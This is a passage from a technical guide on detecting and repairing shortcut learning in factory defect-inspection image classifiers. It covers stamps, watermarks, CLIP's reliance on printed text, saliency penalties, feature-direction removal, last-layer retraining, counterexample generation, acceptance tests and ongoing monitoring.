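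SimCLR and BarlowTwins learned from images without captions, by matching different crops of the same picture. They hardly responded to the logo but had a different weakness. In photographs of people holding fish, their features represented the person much more strongly than the fish. On a test set where the presence of a person no longer helped identify the fish, BarlowTwins fell from 83.1% to 75.6%, while CLIP fell from 86.5% to 83.8%. A plant that photographs suspect parts in an inspector's hand might therefore have more trouble with BarlowTwins than with CLIP. The auditor should test the features against whatever appears in the plant's images.

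To reduce CLIP's reliance on text, the researchers removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to it:

| Feature maps removed | Accuracy, original photographs | Accuracy, logo on every photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five or ten maps almost eliminated the logo's effect without reducing accuracy, while removing 20 also damaged useful features. A plant should choose how many maps to remove using one set of images and measure the result on another. The repair doesn't suit a model that has to inspect the printing, for example to find a smudged date.

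### Testing a CLIP-based inspection system

Inspection systems can use CLIP in two ways, and print can mislead both. A classifier trained on CLIP features can learn the stamp as a shortcut, as other classifiers can, and CLIP makes this easier because it represents print so strongly. A zero-shot system compares each image with phrases such as "a damaged part". It doesn't train on the plant's products, so it cannot learn that a stamp accompanies defects, but a tag with the word "REJECT" or "OK" might match one of the phrases directly.

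Researchers have studied this effect as a form of attack. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, a handwritten label on an object can make CLIP classify the object as whatever the label names. The paper also cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. A typical factory stamp may have a smaller effect, because a lot number is less likely to mislead a model than a word chosen to do so.

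Two recent papers propose defences, though neither is about inspection. *Dyslexify* (2025) looks for the parts of CLIP that process written text, to suppress them. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) argues that this search gets noisier in deeper networks and proposes one that needs no labelled examples.

*FB-CLIP* is a recent zero-shot defect detector with an average AUROC of 92.4% on MVTec AD images. Its developers show failures in which it responded too strongly to colour and material changes on a circuit board and missed subtle damage to the pins. They show none involving printed marks, so an auditor would have to test those separately.

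The auditor can check this with a few extra versions of the addition test, pasting each of these onto the same good parts: the plant's real stamp, the same stamp with its ink scrambled into unreadable shapes, the word "OK", and the word "REJECT" in the same print as "OK". If the real and scrambled stamps change the score equally, the system is probably responding to the ink or its sharp edges. If "OK" and "REJECT" move the score in opposite directions, it is responding to the words, and the plant should keep such tags out of the picture. As with an "inspected" sticker, the auditor should paste the words onto defective parts too.

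## Repairing the data or the model and checking the repair

Once the removal and addition tests confirm a shortcut, engineers can repair the images, the model or both. Repairing the images usually takes less work, though engineers then have to retrain the model. An anomaly detector may need a different repair, such as the input blur. If the classifier still receives stamped images in production, the stamp should stay on until the new model is ready, because the old model would miss far more defects without it.

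### Taking the mark out of the images

The easiest repair is to turn off the stamp in the export program and save the old images again. In the housing example, this affects 990 images and requires no new photographs.

If only the stamped versions exist, engineers can crop or mask the corner. They have to do this to every image, including those in production, or the model can learn to use the mask as a new shortcut. Cropping works if the stamp doesn't overlap the part. It doesn't help if the stamp covers metal that might be damaged, or if the review station also has a different lamp.

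Shimizu, Nagata and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing defective region visualization in industrial products using Grad-CAM*, replace everything outside the target area with random patterns during training. They demonstrate the effect with Grad-CAM heatmaps, which don't establish how much the model's behaviour changed. For marks whose position varies between images, *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) trains a "lens" that erases small marks before classification. If the lens was allowed to change too much, the classifier did poorly on the original images. Scratches are also small and predictive, so a plant would have to check that the lens doesn't erase them.

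Taking new photographs is more work, but photographing good and defective parts in the same way also removes differences in lamp, background and camera. Since 90% of the defective housings went through the review station, one way to match them is to send 90% of the good ones through it too, which means about 8,000 more photographs. Photographing the 990 reviewed housings again on the line camera takes an eighth of the work, and the results look like production images. This is only possible if the plant has kept the parts.

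### Putting the mark on both classes

If the mark has to stay, engineers can make it uninformative by adding it equally often to both classes. Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, tested this on detectors of fake speech. Many speech generators add an inaudible watermark to their output, so a detector can learn that a watermark means "fake".

They trained one detector on unmarked recordings and another with the watermark on every fake and on no genuine recording. For the repair, they trained a third detector on two copies of every recording, one with the watermark and one without. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and missed fakes are equally frequent:

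| Equal error rate on unmarked test recordings | Trained without watermarks | Watermark on fakes only | Watermark on both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 13.8% | 31.2% | 14.4% |
| Second collection | 14.3% | 23.0% | 14.6% |
| Third collection | 18.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |

When Müller and Debus added the watermark to genuine recordings, the detector with the shortcut classified 58% of them as fake. Adding it changed the repaired detector's false alarm rate by less than one percentage point. On test data where only the fakes had the watermark, the detector with the shortcut had the lowest error rate, 0.7%.

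Müller and Debus also found the shortcut in a commercial detector, whose vendor confirmed that its training data included a lot of watermarked synthetic speech. Adding the watermark to 100 genuine recordings raised the number classified as fake from 4 to 13. The detector caught nearly all the fakes with or without the watermark, so a removal test alone would have missed the problem, as with the batch stamp on steel. They could not retrain this detector, so the repair is untested on a commercial product.

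The repair was less complete on photographs. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that many training images of the class "carton" in ImageNet have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. Overlaying a similar watermark on every validation image lowered the accuracy of a standard network by 25.4 percentage points. After Li and colleagues retrained the network with watermarks on randomly chosen images, the drop was 5.8 points, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. They retrained only the last layer, which may explain why some of the effect remained.

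For the housings, this repair works best with an export program that can save every image with and without the stamp. Otherwise, the engineers would have to paste the stamp onto 8,010 more good housings to match the 90% share among the defective ones. The pasted stamp has to match the real one, or the model may learn to tell them apart. Neither method deals with the review station's lamp.

### Penalising saliency outside the defect

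If engineers cannot correct the images, they can change what the training rewards. One approach adds a penalty for saliency in the wrong place. It is often called "right for the right reasons", after a 2017 paper by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez. In the version that Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested, the loss for one image is

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell+\lambda\sum_p s_p\,(1-m_p).$$

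Here $\ell$ is the usual cross-entropy. The saliency $s_p$ of pixel $p$ comes from the gradient of the true class's score, made positive and scaled so the values add up to 1. The mask $m_p$ is 1 inside the relevant region and 0 outside, so the sum is the share of saliency outside that region. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If 80% of the saliency is outside the region and $\lambda=0.5$, the penalty is 0.4.

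The method requires a mask for every training image, including the good ones. A good housing has no defect to outline, and an empty mask would make the penalty constant, so the penalty would not affect training. For good housings, the mask could cover all the metal. If the mark is already known, outlining only the mark and penalising the saliency on it is less work.

Dembinsky and colleagues asked whether networks with better-looking heatmaps also behave differently. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a background linked to the type of clothing, or a colour tint over the whole image. They compared saliency penalties with a simpler method, which uses the same masks to add copies of the training images that show only the clothing on a plain background. They tested the networks on images where the cue no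 longer indicated the class.

| Largest average gain, in percentage points | Accuracy without the link | Share of saliency on the clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency penalties | 1.6 | 14 |
| Methods that alter the training images | 4.8 | smaller |

The foreground-only copies worked best for the coloured square and for strongly linked backgrounds. Networks trained with them became better at recognising clothing shown alone, and in most cases worse at guessing the class from the cue alone. No method worked reliably against the tint, which a mask can't separate from the clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the value of $\lambda$ that did best on the test images, so all the gains may be slightly overstated. They did this for every method, so the comparison between methods is still fair.

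A heatmap can improve without a matching change in behaviour, in part because the penalty depends only on relative saliency. Suppose the gradients add up to 4 on the stamp and 1 on the crack, so 80% of the saliency is on the stamp. If training raises the crack's total to 16, the stamp's share falls to 20%, but a slight change to the stamp still moves the score as much as before.

Dong and colleagues save the work of drawing masks by training a first model and using its saliency maps to guide a second. The quality of the guidance depends on the first model. If that model relies on a stamp, its maps will direct the second model to the stamp too.

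### Removing the mark's direction from the features

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) works on the network's internal features instead of its heatmaps. At a given layer, the network represents each image as a list of numbers, or feature vector, $a$. Engineers compare the vectors of images with and without the mark to find the direction $v$ (a vector of length 1) in which the mark shifts them. The projective version, P-ClArC, then moves every vector back along this direction to the average position $\bar a_0$ of unmarked images:

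$$a'=a-\big(v^\top(a-\bar a_0)\big)\,v.$$

Suppose the features are two numbers, the first for cracks and the second for print. Unstamped housings average (2, 1), and a cracked housing with a stamp has (5, 5). If the stamp's direction is (0, 1), the correction changes (5, 5) to (5, 1), which lowers the print value to the unstamped average and keeps the crack value.

The direction is easy to get wrong because most stamped housings are defective and most unstamped ones are good, so the difference between the two groups includes cracks as well as print. If the resulting direction is (0.6, 0.8), the corrected vector is (2, 1), which is the same as an average unstamped housing and no longer represents the crack. Calculating the direction from pairs of images that differ only in the stamp is therefore better.

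P-ClArC requires marked and unmarked examples and access to the model's layers, but no retraining, so it suits a plant that must quickly repair a model already in use. A later version, RR-ClArC, fine-tunes the model with a penalty on how strongly the score responds to changes along $v$.

### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps all the features and retrains only the last layer, on data where every combination of label and mark is equally common. This takes little computation, but somebody has to record which images have the mark. The rarest combination also limits the size of this balanced set. The housing example has only 90 stamped good housings, so the set has at most 360 images, 90 from each of the four combinations.

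DFR can only work if the network's existing features represent the defect. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tested it on two kinds of network and measured accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and cues with the most errors. For a pretrained network that classified birds, with a planted watermark and a linked background, DFR raised this accuracy from 66.5% to 89.6%. For networks trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with four planted cues, DFR raised it from 0% to only 43.6%, while retraining the entire network on images with all four cues randomised gave 70.9%.

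Alavi also retrained the last layer on edited images instead of balanced ones. This gave 95.7% for the birds but only 19.0% for the cats and dogs, apparently because the second network had never learned good features for them. A plant that trained its own network from scratch on stamped images could have the same problem.

### Training on generated counterexamples

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, developed a method that doesn't require anyone to know what the mark is. An image generator alters each training image until the classifier changes its prediction. A "teacher", who can be a person, then checks whether the relevant feature changed. If the generator only removed the stamp from a cracked housing, the teacher rejects the change, and the altered image goes into the training data with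 its original label, "defective". The classifier then trains again on the enlarged set.

Bender and colleagues compared this method, called CFKD, with the other repairs on photographs of faces. The task was to recognise smiles, and a planted copyright tag in the corner was linked to smiling. They also used microscope images of tissue, where the task was to find cancer and the hospital was linked to the label. Each set had 1,000 images. The score is the average accuracy over the four combinations of label and misleading cue, and guessing gives 50%:

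| Repair | What it requires | Smiles, with copyright tag | Cancer, with hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| DFR | Mark labels and images of every combination | 53.0% | 71.9% |
| P-ClArC | Marked and unmarked examples | 65.9% | 72.1% |
| RR-ClArC | The same, plus fine-tuning | 68.7% | 81.3% |
| CFKD | An image generator and a teacher | 79.6% | 78.7% |

Bender and colleagues point out that the other methods had an advantage because they received perfect labels for the misleading cue. CFKD had an advantage too, because its teacher in this comparison was a network trained on extra data without the misleading link, which a plant wouldn't have. A human teacher also improved the classifier in a simpler experiment with grey squares. A teacher that answered at random reduced it to guessing, so careless reviewing can make a classifier much worse.

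CFKD also depends on a good generator. Of the four that Bender and colleagues tried, only one gave a large improvement on all three datasets in this test. The method makes most sense when the mark is unknown, or when it always accompanies the label and leaves no exceptions to learn from. DFR and RR-ClArC could not run in the latter case. If the engineers already know the problem is a stamp in the corner, they can create similar counterexamples with an ordinary image editor.

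### When a repair exposes another shortcut

The images from the review station might also have a darker background than those from the line camera. A repair that removes only the stamp can then cause new errors.

Li and colleagues demonstrated this with composite pictures of cars. The network had to distinguish city cars from country cars, and both the scenery and an object beside the car (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) matched the type of car in 95% of the training images. The table shows how far accuracy dropped, in percentage points, when one of these cues was misleading:

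| Training | Misleading scenery | Misleading object |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.6 | 11.3 |
| Last layer retrained, balanced for scenery | 9.8 | 13.6 |
| Whole network trained on a subset balanced for scenery | none | 36.4 |

Balancing for the object instead made the network more vulnerable to the scenery. When Li and colleagues balanced the subset for both cues, the drops were under 5 points, but so few images remained that normal accuracy fell to 71%. Their own method trains a separate last layer for each known cue and combines the results. It reduced the drops to 2.1 and 2.7 points, with normal accuracy at 96.7%.

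Alavi offers a simple explanation, in which each cue adds to or subtracts from the score. Suppose a crack adds 2 points towards "defective". The stamp adds 1.5 if present and subtracts 1.5 if absent, and the background adds 2.5 if dark and subtracts 2.5 if light. The model flags a housing if the total is positive. A cracked housing with a stamp and a light background gets

$$2+1.5-2.5=1,$$

so the model flags it. After a repair that removes only the stamp's influence, the total is −0.5 and the model misses the crack. The background has no more influence than before, but the stamp no longer compensates for it. Cracked housings with no stamp and a light background improve from −2 to −0.5, though the model still misses them.

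The bird photographs showed the same pattern. Removing the influence of the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 85.8%. When the repair covered both cues, worst-group accuracy reached 98.2%. Alavi proves the general rule only for a simplified linear model and states in the preprint that AI tools helped develop the theory and run the experiments. Li and colleagues' independent results still make the practical warning credible.

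Editing training images can make their labels wrong. If an editor erases the crack along with the stamp, the image shows a good housing but is still labeled "defective". In Alavi's bird experiment, giving 5% of the edited images the wrong bird lowered accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4% when the repair covered only the background. Someone should therefore check a random sample of the edits. Even if 50 edits are all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, so a larger sample is worthwhile.

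### Accepting the repair

The plant should set its acceptance limits before the repair and test the new model on images that played no part in it. For the housing classifier, the tests would be:

1. Repeat the addition test. The stamp should cause no more rejections of good housings than a neutral patch does.
2. Repeat the removal test. Erasing the stamp from defective housings should cause no more misses than erasing an equally large unmarked area.
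3. Measure recall on defective housings that never had a stamp. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, the model has to find all of 59 such housings, or 92 of 93. The held-out set has only 20, so the plant needs to collect more.
4. Count the errors separately for every combination of label, stamp and background, because a repair can improve some combinations and worsen others.
5. Compute new average heatmaps and look for hot regions that the old model didn't have. Each of them needs its own removal and addition tests.

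The edit tests should compare scores as well as predictions. In one of Alavi's experiments, a network had learned eight interchangeable cues, and changing one rarely changed the prediction because the others outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found none of the cues in three of five runs, while a test based on scores found all eight in every run.

The control edit also has to resemble the real one. When Alavi compared suspected cues with mild changes such as flips and colour shifts, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 harmless edits. With a control of the same type, such as swapping one background for another of the same kind, it confirmed none.

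Held-out accuracy is a poor acceptance test because the shortcut still works on the held-out images. Suppose the repaired housing classifier finds 85% of defects, with or without a stamp, and rejects 2% of good housings. On the old held-out set, its accuracy is 96.7%, compared with 97.0% for the old model, and recall fell from 97% to 85%. But recall on unstamped defects rose from 70% to 85%, which is the improvement the plant needs. If 85% is still too low, the classifier probably needs more examples of defects.

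The results of the saliency penalties show that a better heatmap alone is not enough to pass a repair. In Dembinsky and colleagues' study, when backgrounds were strongly linked, training on foreground-only copies made the network more accurate and less reliant on the background, but all six saliency methods became less faithful. An auditor who judged that network by its heatmaps might have rejected a successful repair.

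### When to repeat the audit

A passed audit applies to one trained model and one way of producing images. The plant should repeat it after retraining the model, and after any change to the camera, lens, lamp, production line, product label, export software or resizing code. A new supplier or process setting can also make a repeat necessary, because it may change the surface of good parts.

After some changes, engineers can run a smaller check before deciding whether to repeat the full audit. For new software, they can run the same few hundred raw images through the old and new versions and compare the scores. For a new camera or lamp, they can photograph the same parts before and after the change. If the scores shift or verdicts change, they need to repeat the full audit. A new label needs its own addition test before it goes onto the line, because no earlier test covered it.

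Between audits, the plant can track the saliency ratio of fixed regions, such as the four corners, the fixture and the label area. Each week, a program draws a random sample of images from every station and predicted class, computes the "defective" heatmaps and records each region's average ratio. The saliency method, layer and scaling have to stay the same, and a retrained model needs a new baseline.

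Suppose the lower right corner has an average ratio of 1.2 after the repair, with a standard deviation of 0.6 between images. For weekly samples of 100 images, the standard error is 0.06, so an alarm limit three standard errors above the average is 1.38. A single image with a ratio of 24, which the original stamp could produce, would raise that week's average to about 1.43 and trigger the alarm. If a new mark appears on 1% of images, the chance of sampling at least one of them is 63% in one week and 98% over four weeks. Images from the same shift resemble each other, so a limit based on how much the weekly averages varied during a period without problems is safer.

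The program should also process the same set of stored raw images every week. If the ratio changes on these as well, the cause is in the software or the model. If it changes only on new images, something has changed on the line. Either way, the engineers should look at the images with the highest ratios and run the addition test on whatever they find.
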